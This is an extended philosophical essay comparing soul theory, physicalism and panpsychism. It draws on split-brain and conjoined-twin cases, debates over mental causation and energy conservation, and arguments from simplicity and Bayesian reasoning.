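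Bekir and colleagues tested three people 6 to 34 months after surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum, and found the classic split-brain pattern. One woman, TJ, located 26 out of 26 touches when she answered with the touched hand, but only 4 out of 30 when she answered with the other hand. When she held an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing there. A fourth patient, who still had about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, located all ten touches in both conditions. Many of the other tests were very short, and one of the three patients with a complete cut could follow spoken instructions with either hand. Still, the difference between a complete cut and an almost complete one was striking.

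These experiments measure the transfer of information, not how many subjects there are. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides, agree that the evidence can't yet settle that question. A patient might be one subject with a poorly integrated stream of experience, or two subjects who coordinate their behaviour. They also mention stranger possibilities, such as two subjects who share some of their experiences, or a fractional number of subjects. They propose asking a patient to choose silently among four options by imagining different things, then using brain scans to read the choice made by each half of the brain. Unrelated choices would count strongly against a single mind.

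Neither soul theory nor panpsychism predicted what the experiments would show, and both are compatible with either result. A soul without parts can't be cut in half, but a soul theorist can say that one soul now receives information through two poorly connected channels. Hasker could also say that a divided brain produces a second soul. A panpsychist can say that cutting the connection breaks one large subject into two, or that enough of the connection remains for there to be only one.

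### Two girls who share a taste

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006, are conjoined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects their thalami. The journalist Susan Dominus described them in the *New York Times Magazine* in 2011. Krista liked ketchup and Tatiana did not, and their family said Tatiana would try to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it. The girls had different personalities, and each called herself "I". The evidence is mostly testimony from people close to them, without the controls used in the experiments on surgical patients.

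If the twins have one experience of ketchup between them, an experience can belong to two subjects. This would fit Roelofs's view that subjects can share experiences, but it would be a problem for Lowe, who distinguishes one person's pain from another's by whose it is. But a soul theorist can say that signals from Krista's tongue cause two similar experiences, one in each soul. Tatiana would make the same face in either case, so her behaviour can't show which account is right.

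The surgical patients are a more serious problem for the claim that a simple soul explains unity. If such a patient has one soul, which sees "hot" and sees "dog" but does not experience the two words together, then having one soul is not enough to unify experiences. Parfit made a similar point by imagining a man who could temporarily disconnect the halves of his brain during a physics exam and work on a problem in two separate streams of thought. If both streams belong to him, the fact that they are his doesn't explain why the thoughts within each stream go together.

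A soul theorist could insist that experiences belong to the same soul only if the soul has them together. But then saying that they belong to one soul restates their unity without explaining it. The soul's simplicity does explain why no smaller subjects had to combine, which is an advantage over constitutive panpsychism, but it doesn't explain why the concert-goer experiences the red and the note together. Hasker may be best able to explain the surgical patients, because a brain that produces one soul might produce two after surgeons divide it. On his theory, though, the organisation of the brain determines how many subjects there are.

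## How could experience move a body?

The woman at the stove may have snatched her hand away by reflex, before she felt anything. But she then went to the tap, and she would say she went because her hand hurt. If the pain belonged to a soul, an event in something immaterial moved her body across the kitchen. Critics ask how such unlike things could affect each other, what ties one soul to one body, how a soul could act without violating the conservation of energy, and what a soul could add if every movement already has a sufficient physical cause. In *Giving Dualism Its Due*, Lycan admits that he had often cited the standard objections to souls quickly, as most materialists do, but after forty years as a materialist he decided that soul theorists could give credible answers to them.

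### Elisabeth's question

Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes in a letter of May 1643 how a soul that was only a thinking thing could "affect the bodily spirits", the fine fluid that physiologists of the time thought worked the muscles. The University of Notre Dame's *Elisabeth on dualism* (2018) points out that she agreed that minds affect bodies and wanted to know how. Descartes answered that everyone knows from experience that thought can move the body, and that she could think of the soul as having matter and extension if this helped. Elisabeth replied in July that her senses showed her that her soul moved her body, but not how. She also questioned him on other subjects, and he wrote his *Passions of the Soul* at her request, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Elisabeth, Princess of Bohemia*.

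A better answer than Descartes's is that the question depends on thinking of causes as things that push, since something without a surface can't push a muscle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "billiard ball" picture, and physicists gave it up long ago, when they accepted forces that act without contact. And if causation is only regular succession, as many readers take Hume to have held, decisions cause movements as long as movements reliably follow them.

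Anyone who finds this evasive probably agrees with Nagel that a true cause makes its effect intelligible. Soul theorists can't meet that standard, but, as Lycan argued, property dualists are no better off. Even property dualists who think experiences have no effects must still hold that the brain produces something non-physical. So Elisabeth's question is a reason to want a closer connection between experience and matter than any dualist offers.

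### Which soul, which body?

Jaegwon Kim raised a more precise difficulty in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005). Suppose two guns go off at the same moment and two people die. We can work out which gun killed which person from where the guns were and which way they pointed. Now suppose two souls make the same decision at the same moment and two arms go up. If souls have no location, it is hard to say what makes the first soul, rather than the second, the cause of the first arm's movement.

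Biola University's *Why Does My Soul Act on My Particular Body* quotes a reply from the philosopher Gregory Ganssle, who starts from God's actions. When God wills the Red Sea to part, the content of his will determines which sea parts, and his location doesn't matter. If this is coherent, something other than space could pair causes with effects. The reply is less helpful for human souls. On this account God's will can't fail, but a woman can't raise a stranger's arm by willing it to rise. The content of a will also can't explain why a burn on her hand causes pain in her soul rather than someone else's, since the burn doesn't cause pain through an act of will.

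Hasker can say that a soul goes with the brain that produced it. But producing is a causal relation, so if two similar brains produced two souls at once, Kim could ask which brain produced which soul. Soul theorists can also give souls a location, as Lycan would, or say that each soul has the power to act on only one body. Kim thinks two things could not differ only in their powers. Someone who disagrees must accept an unexplained fact for every person, which is untidy but not contradictory. McKay, in *Problems with the "Problems" with Psychophysical Causation*, thinks the pairing problem fails, along with the objections from mystery and causal closure.

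### Where would the energy come from?

Leibniz objected in the seventeenth century that a soul could not move a body without violating conservation laws. In *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, Cucu and Pitts (2019) complain that later critics, including Dennett, have confused this objection with Elisabeth's question.

1. If non-physical minds influenced brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
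2. Energy is conserved in brains, as a matter of physical necessity.
3. So non-physical minds do not influence brains.

"Conserved" here means that the energy in any region changes only by flowing across the region's boundary. In the same way, if nobody is born or dies in a room, the number of people there changes only when someone enters or leaves. Conserved energy doesn't have to be constant, and in a living brain it can't be, because the brain takes in and gives off energy all the time.

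Many dualists have rejected the first premise. C. D. Broad suggested that a mind might redirect energy already in the brain, and C. J. Ducasse suggested that energy might vanish in one place while an equal amount appeared in another. Cucu and Pitts answer that energy which jumps between places is not conserved in the modern sense, which requires it to pass through the space between them. W. D. Hart proposed that minds have their own energy, which they trade with the body. Cucu and Pitts ask what rate of change in a belief would balance the kinetic energy of a one-gram mass moving at two metres per second.

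They reject the second premise instead. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that energy is conserved when the laws governing a system stay the same over time, and that momentum is conserved when they are the same everywhere. The converse also holds, so energy is not conserved when the laws change over time. If a mind acts on a brain at some moments and not at others, the brain's behaviour depends on the time in a way that no physical law accounts for, and energy is not conserved in that brain.

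Cucu and Pitts demonstrate this with a simple model, which they use against a proposal of Lowe's. Lowe once suggested that a mind might act by slightly altering a constant of nature, such as the charge of the electron, and hoped that this would not create any energy. The model has one field, φ, in one dimension of space, and one quantity, *k*, that is normally constant. If ρ is the density of energy at a point and *j* is the flow of energy past it, the equations of the field imply

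∂ρ/∂t + ∂j/∂x = ½ φ² ∂k/∂t

The left side is the rate at which energy appears at a point without having flowed in from neighbouring points. While *k* stays fixed, the right side is zero and energy is conserved. When a mind changes *k*, the right side becomes nonzero wherever there is a field, so energy appears or disappears. Lowe's proposal therefore fails. But energy is still conserved wherever *k* stays fixed, so a mind at work in one place does not disturb conservation anywhere else. Cucu and Pitts remark that engineers therefore need not worry, as long as machines such as refrigerators contain no souls.

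The conditional reply is that energy is conserved in a system when nothing outside the physical world acts on it. Interactionist dualists think that minds act on brains, so they deny that brains meet this condition. To insist that energy must be conserved in a brain is to assume that no soul acts on it, which is the point in dispute. J. Brian Pitts also sets out this reply in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind* (2019).

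Cucu and Pitts are right that nobody can refute the existence of souls just by citing a conservation law. But physicists have relied on conservation in every kind of matter they have studied, and brains are made of the same particles as everything else. Cucu and Pitts concede that, without arguments for interaction, making an exception for the brain would be like thinking that conservation holds everywhere except on Venus. People who already have good reason to believe in souls can therefore use the conditional reply to defend that belief, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to believe in them.

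Some dualists think physicists have already given up the law of energy conservation. Collins, in *Modern Physics and the Energy Conservation Objection to Mind-Body Dualism*, argues that the objection fails given the role conservation plays in current physics. Energy is not conserved in the ordinary way in general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, so he asks why it must be conserved in the brain. Pitts thinks general relativity makes matters worse for dualists. The theory does have conservation laws, although physicists find them hard to interpret, and its equations tie matter and gravity together so tightly that they leave little room for an outside influence on matter. In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), Pitts finds that in the simplest case a mind's influence would have to be the same at every place and time, and therefore zero. More complicated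 models may allow more influence, so this result is a difficulty for dualists but does not yet disprove their view.

### Is there anything left for a soul to do?

If causal closure is true, physical causes are sufficient for everything that bodies do, so a soul would not be needed to move a body even if it could do so without violating the conservation laws. Closure is also the main premise in a popular argument for physicalism.

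1. Mental events affect what bodies do.
2. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
3. Bodily movements do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So the mental events that affect bodies are physical events.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), David Papineau traces the history of the second premise, partly to show that physicalism is more than a fashion. The mechanists of the early seventeenth century thought that only colliding particles could move matter, so a soul like Descartes's could not move a body. Newton's followers accepted mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism. The conservation of energy, which physicists adopted in the middle of the nineteenth century, still allowed mental forces if they obeyed strict laws. In the twentieth century, physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that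 required forces beyond those at work outside living bodies. By the 1950s few scientists believed in special mental forces, and philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism.

Papineau's second argument is from the success of physics. Forces that once looked special have repeatedly turned out to be cases of a few basic forces, so a mental force would probably turn out to be one too. He concludes that closure has been "fully established by over a century of empirical research".

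Gibb, in *Physical Determinability*, replies that conservation does not imply closure, even if there is no mental energy. Papineau must also assume that nothing can redistribute energy without supplying some, and that a non-physical event could contribute to a physical effect only by changing or redistributing energy. Gibb denies the second assumption. In her view, a mental event is a "double preventer": it prevents something that would have prevented the movement. For example, a signal in the brain might be going to raise an arm unless another neural event blocks it. The decision to raise the arm prevents that other event, so the signal raises the arm. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* also uses a case of double prevention to argue that the laws of physics don't entail closure.

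Gibb has found a gap in the argument from conservation, but the argument from physiology is harder for her to answer. If a decision stops a neural event that would otherwise have occurred, a physiologist who watched closely enough would see such events fail to occur for no physical reason. Papineau claims that nobody has seen this.

Papineau argues that closure can apply to chances, so the chance events that quantum theory apparently allows don't by themselves make room for souls. If the physical past fixes the odds of each outcome, a soul that made a difference would have to change those odds. *Varieties of Causal Closure* points out that this doesn't cover events with no cause at all, not even one that fixes their odds, but a soul wouldn't cause those events either.

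### What would settle it

In *Turning the Tables*, Cucu argues that physiology supports dualism. When people move without an external cue, activity rises first in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, then at the front of the cortex, then in the areas that prepare and control movement, which send signals down the spinal cord to the muscles. Cucu asks what makes the first neurons in this sequence fire faster.

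Cucu considers the possible physical causes. He rules out sensory signals because the experimenters excluded cues, and hormones because they are generally too slow. An unusually fast molecule might hit a protein in a neuron's membrane and change its shape, but he thinks such accidents are too rare. At the junction between a frog's nerve and muscle, for example, each release site spontaneously releases its chemical messenger only about once every 100 to 1,000 seconds. He rejects quantum events for similar reasons. He concludes that no known mechanism explains the first firings while conserving energy, and that the mind is the obvious candidate. He admits that nobody has researched exactly this question, and that future researchers might find the missing mechanism.

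Cucu argues by elimination, but he rules out too much. He sets aside pacemaker cells, which fire without any input, because he thinks they probably exist only in the heart. But physiologists have recorded pacemaker neurons in the brain, including in the basal ganglia, where his sequence starts. There may also be no first neuron to explain. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that activity in the brain rises and falls all the time, and that an uncued movement begins when it happens to cross a threshold. Cucu answers that the mind might cause these fluctuations. It might, but we would expect the activity of billions of noisy, connected cells to fluctuate anyway.

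To show that a soul acts on the brain, researchers would have to find that neurons involved in decisions fire at times, or at rates, that their physical surroundings don't explain, and that the discrepancy varies with what the person decides. Cucu's criterion is a gain of energy in a neuron with no matching loss next to it. He and Pitts acknowledged in their joint paper that conservation is very hard to check directly, and thought it more practical to ask whether neuroscience leaves a soul enough room to act. To show the opposite, researchers would need a model that predicts when such neurons fire, or the odds that they will, from physical inputs alone. Nobody has yet done either for a human decision. Closure in the brain is therefore a well-supported generalization from the cells that physiologists have studied.

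Cucu expects a soul's influence to be gentle, because the soul would only nudge a system that is already active. A very gentle influence would explain why nobody has noticed it, but it would also make the failure to find it less informative. *In Defence of Interactionism* (Koksvik, 2006) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who admired the dualism of ordinary people for "daring to face empirical refutation" but expected physical explanations to discredit it eventually.

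### Keeping both souls and closure

Soul theorists who accept closure could say that the trip to the tap had two sufficient causes, one in the brain and one in the soul, just as two bullets can each be enough to kill the same man. The usual objection is that the second cause contributes nothing. Eugene Mills, who defends the two-cause view, replies that a rock can be sufficient to break a window without explaining why it is the third window to break in the house this year. The earlier breakages explain that. His opponents can answer that being third only relates the breakage to other events, whereas a soul is supposed to help make the legs move. Soul theorists who take this option also have to accept that every voluntary act has two sufficient causes, and that the woman's brain would have taken her to the tap without her pain.

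Lowe gave the soul a more important place. In 2008 he proposed that certain brain events produce a mental state at the same instant, and that this state then produces the next brain event. Anyone watching the brain would see one physical event follow another without a gap, as the laws of physics predict, even though the second event could not have happened without the mental state. He had already argued in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* that some forms of dualism are compatible with the strongest plausible closure principles.

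It would look like an extraordinary coincidence if every mental state had exactly the effect we would expect from its physical cause alone. Lowe doubted that it makes sense to call basic laws coincidental. Ralph Weir objects more convincingly that a theory without the hidden link is simpler and explains just as much. By that standard, a dualist should prefer epiphenomenalism.

The biologist Thomas Huxley popularised epiphenomenalism in the nineteenth century, partly because of the reflexes he had seen in frogs. On this view, a soul has experiences but causes nothing, much like the pure awareness of the Samkhya school. William James objected that experiences would have had no reason to evolve if they did nothing. Frank Jackson replied that evolution produces many useless by-products, such as the weight of a polar bear's warm coat. But a thick coat has to be heavy, whereas nothing in physics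 explains why a useful brain state should come with an experience.

Epiphenomenalists also have trouble with evidence. If the woman's pain does nothing, it plays no part in her saying that her hand hurts, and her cry gives other people less reason to think she is in pain. In *The Implausibility of the Causal Closure of the Physical*, Swinburne (2019) uses this kind of argument against research inspired by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet, who compared the timing of brain activity with the moment when people said they had decided to move. Such experiments rely on people's reports of their decisions. Swinburne argues that we can trust these reports only if the decisions help to cause them, so nobody could use the reports to show that mental events never cause physical ones. His argument works well against epiphenomenalists, but physicalists can escape it because they think decisions are brain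 events that cause the reports.

Parallelists think that mental and physical events are coordinated but don't affect each other. The burn doesn't cause the pain, and the pain doesn't cause the walk to the tap. Leibniz thought that God had set up the two series of events to match from the beginning, while his older contemporary Nicolas Malebranche thought that God intervened on each occasion. The theory depends on a great deal of theology, because without God the match would be an unbelievable coincidence.

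Each of these options protects physics by making the soul unnecessary to what people do, or by making its contribution undetectable. Understandably, Swinburne, Hasker and most other recent defenders of souls prefer to reject closure, which makes their view depend on what physiologists find.

### Experience as what causes are in themselves

Panpsychists hope to accept closure without denying that experience affects what we do. On the Russellian version of their view, the woman's pain is part of the intrinsic nature of some of the nerve signals that took her to the tap, so it can affect her movement without being a cause in addition to the physical ones.

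Chalmers considers this one of the main attractions of Russellian panpsychism. A Russellian panpsychist can accept something from both the dualists' zombie argument and the physicalists' closure argument. Chalmers also explains how a whole person's pain could cause things. A billiard ball moves things because its particles do, and a pain could likewise have its effects through the tiny experiences that make it up.

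This requires the pain to consist in those experiences, so the advantage depends on solving the combination problem. Emergentist panpsychists can't claim this advantage so easily. If the new subject affects what the neurons do, they face Papineau's objection that nobody has detected such effects. If it doesn't, it has no more effect on the body than the soul does in Huxley's view. Closer to Truth's *Pitts's Interactionist Dualism* notes that some types of panpsychism could face the same energy problem as dualism.

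Robert Howell argues in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation* (2015) that even in the constitutive version, the feel of an experience has no causal role. Suppose a certain experience underlies negative charge. Electrons repel one another because they are negatively charged, but it seems that a different inner nature, perhaps one with no feeling at all, could have underlain the same charge, and the electrons would then have moved in exactly the same way. Russellian monists can't easily deny this possibility, because many of them accept that there could be something with the structure and behaviour of a human being but a different inner nature. Adapting an argument Kim used against dualists, Howell adds that if the disposition to repel is enough to produce the effect, the feel that goes with it isn't needed.

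Torin Alter and Sam Coleman reply in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation* that something can do a job even if something else could have done it. If a bridge rests on granite piers, the granite holds it up, even if concrete would have done so equally well. Electrons have the disposition because of their inner nature, so the disposition is not a second cause that makes the experience redundant.

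This answers the charge that experience does nothing, but Howell's worry can take another form. Granite holds up a bridge because it is hard, and its pink colour makes no difference. Howell can ask whether the feel of an experience is more like the hardness or the colour. A panpsychist who thinks that basic matter is nothing but experience has a good answer, since matter would then have no other feature to cause its effects. Goff can't give this answer if, as he has suggested, the basic properties also have a non-experiential aspect. The qualities in Coleman's theory might be like the hardness, but awareness of them comes later, and he explains that awareness by what the brain does.

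### Why pain suits avoidance

Even if the woman's pain helps send her to the tap, we still need to explain why something that feels like *that* should make anyone seek relief. People tend to avoid what hurts and pursue what feels good, and they tend to say that they are in pain when they are. Cutter and Dustin Crummett call this general fit between experience and behaviour "psychophysical harmony" in a paper of that name. They point out that we can conceive of creatures with our brains and behaviour whose experiences don't fit. One such creature feels bliss when it is burned, but still runs to the tap, groans, and says that its hand hurts terribly.

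Natural selection seems unable to explain why we are not like this, because it favours animals that keep away from fire, and the blissful creature does so as reliably as we do. James made a similar argument in *The Principles of Psychology*. He argued that if feelings had no effects, burning might as well be delightful and breathing agonising, and he concluded that feelings do have effects. A soul theorist may hold that pain causes the soul to withdraw the body from danger, but it seems just as conceivable that the laws should have made bliss cause withdrawal. Interaction therefore gives pain a role without explaining why pain has that role rather than bliss.

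Cutter and Crummett think the harmony between feelings and behaviour is evidence for God, who would have a reason to arrange things well. Soul theorists and panpsychists who believe in God can use that explanation. Physicalists can say that a pain is a brain state and could not have been a pleasure. Cutter and Crummett reply that, before we know which feeling is which brain state, many pairings look possible, and most of them would have been unharmonious. Physicalists who think pain is partly defined by the behaviour it produces can explain the harmony more easily, because for them a "pain" that nobody tried to avoid would not be a pain, but their account of pain is less natural.

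In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch offers an explanation without appealing to God. She argues that the way pain feels makes a subject try to avoid it, and the way pleasure feels makes a subject try to pursue it. Someone who knows what severe pain is like can see why it has this effect without learning a law. If she is right, the blissful creature is impossible, or possible only if something interferes with the natural effect of its bliss.

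People sometimes choose pain, as when they run marathons, but Mørch can say that other motives outweigh it. Patients with pain asymbolia are a harder case. After certain brain injuries, they report feeling pain but say it doesn't bother them. She can reply that the power belongs to the unpleasantness of ordinary pain, which these patients lack. Her view is less convincing outside pain and pleasure. It is hard to find anything in the look of red that would make someone call it "red" or sort it with tomatoes, and these responses are part of the harmony too.

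Soul theorists could adopt phenomenal powers as well. A soul in pain would then try to escape for an intelligible reason, but a law would still have to connect its effort with the right muscles. Panpsychists don't need this extra law if the effort is what the physical cause is in itself. But on the constitutive version, the movements of the woman's body follow from the powers of countless tiny experiences, and those powers match the ordinary laws of physics. Panpsychists still have to explain why experiences that make electrons repel one another should add up, in a burnt woman's brain, to pain rather than pleasure. On Mørch's own version, in which small subjects fuse into a larger one, her pain can have a power of its own. But then the pain should affect how her neurons behave, and Mørch needs the kind of physiological evidence that Cucu was looking for.

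## Which view is simpler, and does simplicity matter?

The principle of parsimony is usually called Ockham's razor, after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham. According to Brenner's *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*, the Indian Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu appealed to a similar "principle of lightness", that we should prefer theories with fewer unobservable things when all else is equal. Physicalists use the razor to argue against souls, while Goff uses it to argue that electrons are conscious. Whether either argument succeeds depends on what we count, and on why a simpler theory should be more likely to be true.

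### What to count

The table compares four views, on the assumptions that souls affect bodies and that panpsychists think human minds consist in smaller minds or in the mind of the universe.

| View | Kinds of fundamental thing | Conscious subjects | Laws beyond those of physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | One: physical things | People and other conscious animals | None |
| Soul theory | Two: physical things and souls | The same people and animals | Laws linking brains with souls, and perhaps laws for producing souls |
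| Micropsychism | One: particles that are conscious | The same, plus at least one basic type of particle | None, if small minds make up large ones without special laws |
| Cosmopsychism | One: a conscious universe | The same, plus the universe | None, if the cosmic mind yields human minds without special laws |

Soul theorists posit more kinds of thing than physicalists, cosmopsychists and micropsychists, who tie. Soul theorists and physicalists posit the same number of subjects, cosmopsychists need one more, and micropsychists may need something like 10^80 more. Panpsychists match physicalists on the simplicity of their laws only if they solve the combination problem. Goff's hybrid view has less simple laws because it needs special ones to produce subjects and thin out the universe's experience.

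Physicalists do well in every column, but they would do less well if we counted unexplained connections. A dualist needs a law to connect each type of brain state with the experience that goes with it. A physicalist needs an identity, or some other necessary connection, for each of the same pairs. If nobody can explain why a particular brain state is pain, the physicalist has as many unexplained connections as the dualist. Physicalists will answer that an identity, unlike a law, needs no explanation.

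David Lewis thought that only the number of kinds of thing a theory posits matters. If he was right, micropsychism is no less simple with 10^80 tiny subjects than it would be with one. But scientists do seem to care about the number of things as well. Two litres of hydrogen combine with one litre of oxygen to make two litres of steam. Amedeo Avogadro explained this by supposing that each molecule of oxygen contains two atoms, which can end up in different molecules of water. Four atoms or eight would have fitted the experiment equally well. Baron and Tallant (2018), in *Do not revise Ockham’s razor without necessity*, follow Daniel Nolan in thinking that one fault of those alternatives is that they posit more atoms than necessary.

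A micropsychist can reply that she posits the same particles as the physicalist and adds only that electrons have experience. That is still an addition, unless electrons must have some inner nature anyway and experience is that nature.

### Counting only what is fundamental

Jonathan Schaffer proposes that when we judge a theory's simplicity, we count only fundamental things and not whatever consists in them. In his example, Esther has a successful theory with 100 types of fundamental particle. Feng then discovers that 10 types of string make up all of Esther's particles. Feng's theory is clearly an improvement, even though it includes 110 types of thing and Esther's only 100. Philosophers call Schaffer's rule "the Laser". In *The Razor and the Laser*, Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra argue against Schaffer's case for the rule, but they see a deep insight behind it, that not all of a theory's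 commitments need count against it.

On this way of counting, human minds add nothing to the total for a physicalist or a constitutive panpsychist, because those minds consist in something else. A soul theorist has to count every soul. Even Hasker does, because he thinks a brain causes a soul, not that the soul consists in what the brain does. Cosmopsychists seem to do best, with only one fundamental thing. But a physicalist can also take the universe to be the only fundamental thing, without making it conscious, so the low count doesn't depend on consciousness.

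Baron and Tallant doubt that Schaffer's example supports his rule. They argue that Feng's theory is deeper and more unified than Esther's, which is good reason to prefer it even if the extra strings count against it. They also think that scientists count non-fundamental things against a theory. In the 1950s, biologists wanted to explain why regions separated by natural barriers usually have different species, and why some, such as Madeira and North Africa, share many. Croizat explained the general pattern partly by the movement of land masses, and his critics objected that he was positing a new kind of thing. Nobody thinks tectonic plates are fundamental, so if Schaffer is right, this objection should have carried no weight.

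The example shows how biologists reasoned, but it is poor evidence about how they should have reasoned, since the continents do move. A better objection to Schaffer's rule is that it is too permissive if the universe is the only fundamental thing. Only fundamental things count against a theory's simplicity under the rule, so a cosmopsychist could add a separate mind for every particle and teacup without making her theory less simple.

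### Colouring in the rest of the world

In Oxford University Press' *Are electrons conscious?* (2017), Goff argues from simplicity to panpsychism, starting from the Russellian view of physics.

1. Physics leaves open the intrinsic nature of matter.
2. All we know about that nature is that some matter, the matter in brains, is conscious.
3. The simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter resembles the part we know about.
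4. So we have some reason to think that all matter has a conscious nature.

Goff compares this with physicists' preference for special relativity over Lorentz's theory, which makes the same predictions but is more complicated. *The Silence of Physics* (Dainton, 2021) quotes a passage in which Goff likens the world of physics to a black-and-white structure. In his picture, consciousness colours in the brains of organisms, and he would colour in everything else with "the same pen".

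*Is Panpsychism Simple?* (Taylor, 2018) replies on behalf of panprotopsychists, who think the hidden properties of matter are not conscious. Both sides believe in human and animal experience. Panpsychists also believe that particles have experiences, so they posit more types and vastly more instances of experience. Goff's suggestion that basic properties have a further, unknown aspect makes his view even less simple. For each unknown property a panprotopsychist posits, Goff posits both an unknown aspect and an experience.

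Goff answers that a panpsychist at least knows something about every piece of matter, whereas a panprotopsychist knows nothing about what any of it is in itself. Taylor thinks this is circular. Suppose someone looking at a closed box says that it contains a ball because, if we accept this, we at least know something about what is inside. We know it only if there is a ball in the box, and our wanting to know what is inside is not evidence that there is one.

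Taylor also denies that similarity between large and small things makes a theory better. Physicists have found that small things often behave very differently from large ones, and he thinks they discover similarities rather than assume them. Goff suggested to him that we would reject a theory on which gravity stopped working in some part of the universe. Taylor says we would reject it because we have independent grounds for thinking that gravity acts on everything with mass. But physicists arrived at that law by assuming that matter they had not examined is like matter they had, so Taylor is wrong to give this kind of reasoning no weight.

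The main weakness is that brains may not be a representative sample of matter. A geologist who has examined one rock can guess that the next will be similar, but not if the first came from inside a volcano and the next is on a beach. Brains are among the most unusual arrangements of matter we know of, and consciousness may depend on that arrangement. Taylor adds that a whole can be conscious even if none of its parts are. Panpsychists dispute this, but they do so with the arguments about emergence that Goff hoped to do without.

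Dainton asks how much of the world the sample covers. If all atoms were alike, as in the simplest ancient atomism, whatever was true of the atoms in a brain would be true of all the others. By 1827 John Dalton's list had 36 elements, each with its own kind of atom, and one could reasonably have wondered whether only some kinds were conscious. Current physics has 17 basic types of particle. The processes in a brain involve only electrons, two kinds of quark, and the gluons and photons that carry forces between them. So even if consciousness is the inner nature of everything in a brain, attributing it to muons and neutrinos takes a further step.

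Panpsychists disagree about how a particle's inner nature relates to its behaviour, and Dainton sees a problem on either view. Strawson and Mørch think that the inner nature determines the behaviour. If so, great differences in behaviour are some evidence of different inner natures, and particles do behave very differently. For example, any number of photons can share a quantum state, but no two electrons can, which is why matter takes up room. A panpsychist can reply that all particles exist in space and time, have energy and obey laws, so they may have the same general kind of nature. This is fair, but the conclusion then depends on which similarities we think are important.

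Goff thinks that the same inner nature could go with quite different behaviour, which avoids this difficulty. Dainton then offers him a simpler theory. Perhaps only some particles, such as electrons and the two common quarks, have an inner nature, and the others are nothing more than what they do. This hybrid view escapes Russell's complaint that things can't all be defined only by their relations to each other, because some particles have a nature of their own. It posits fewer inner natures than panpsychism but divides particles into two very different groups, so which theory is simpler again depends on what we count.

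A soul theorist can object earlier, to Goff's second premise. She thinks that her experiences belong to her soul, so they reveal nothing about the inner nature of her brain, and she has no sample of conscious matter to generalise from. When Goff discusses pens and colours, he explicitly assumes that substance dualism is false. This is reasonable in an argument with other Russellian monists, but it would beg the question against someone who believes in souls. She could even copy the argument. If the only inner nature she knows is that of an immaterial subject, the simplest guess would be that everything is made of immaterial subjects, which is roughly what Leibniz believed. Most modern soul theorists find that conclusion absurd, which suggests that the inference is weak when the sample is so small.

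Goff argues separately against dualism. He wrote in reply to a reader of his article that we can't definitely rule it out, but that panpsychism is more parsimonious, all things being equal. In *The Problem with Materialism and the Explanatory Power of Panpsychism*, he holds that materialists, dualists and panpsychists can accept the same findings about the brain and interpret them differently. If so, no experiment can favor panpsychism over dualism, and he needs a reason to think that the theory with fewer kinds of thing is more likely to be true.

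### When a simpler theory is more probable

Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, tells us how much to believe a theory after learning some evidence. For a theory H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the theory's probability before we have the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. P(E) is how probable the evidence was overall. To compare a simple theory S with a complex theory C, we can divide one version of the rule by the other, and P(E) drops out:

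P(S | E) / P(C | E) = [P(S) / P(C)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | C)]

So a simple theory can be more probable because it has a higher prior, because it has a higher likelihood, or both.

The probability of a theory of mind, as used here, is how confident it is reasonable to be that the theory is true. Such probabilities make sense even if, as many philosophers think, theories of mind are necessarily true or necessarily false. Brenner points out that claims about the billionth digit of pi are also necessarily true or necessarily false, yet someone who has no idea what that digit is should still be more confident that it is even than that it is a 3.

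In *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, Huemer (2009) thinks the best defence of parsimony concerns likelihoods. Suppose a simple theory allows two possible outcomes and gives each a probability of 1/2. A more complex theory allows those two and two others, and gives each of the four a probability of 1/4. If one of the shared outcomes occurs, and the theories were equally probable beforehand, the simple theory is now twice as probable as the complex one. The simple theory was also easier to refute, since either of the other two outcomes would have ruled it out.

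Theories often become more flexible as they posit more things. When Urbain Le Verrier explained oddities in the orbit of Uranus by positing Neptune, he could adjust the mass and orbit of one planet to fit the observations. If he had posited 83 planets, he would have had 166 quantities to adjust and could have fit a far wider range of observations.

Huemer tests this explanation with an example. A man is at home when his lamp and computer go off at the same moment. A power failure is a better explanation than a burnt-out bulb and a computer crash, because a power failure would stop both devices at once, while the other two events could have happened at any two times. If he instead comes home after six months away and finds both devices off, one cause is still simpler than two. But power failures are usually short, so one would have to have begun just before he returned, whereas the bulb and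 the computer had six months to fail. The more complex explanation is now better. Once we have compared the likelihoods, it would be arbitrary to favor the power failure further because it is simpler.

### Four defences of parsimony

Huemer considers three other explanations of why simplicity might indicate truth, and argues that none of the four supports physicalism over dualism. *Philosophers should prefer simpler theories* (Bradley 2017) argues that three of the four apply to philosophy.

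One defence of simplicity is that scientists prefer simple theories and have been very successful, so the preference is probably a good guide to truth. Huemer replies that philosophers have no comparable successes, and that we can't tell whether simplicity also works in philosophy until we know why it works in science. Bradley thinks the defence is circular even for science. To conclude that scientists have found truths, we have to dismiss theories in which an evil demon makes false theories look successful, presumably because they are needlessly complicated.

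Another defence of simplicity starts from the fact that any subject has a simplest theory but no most complex one. The probabilities of all the levels of complexity must add up to 1, so they must eventually shrink towards zero, as in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Huemer notes that they need not shrink at every step, so the second level could still be more probable than the first. He also denies that physicalism and dualism are levels in such a series, because both sides believe in pains and brain states and disagree about how the two are related. Bradley answers that they end up disagreeing about how many basic kinds of thing there are, and that there could be one, two or any higher number.

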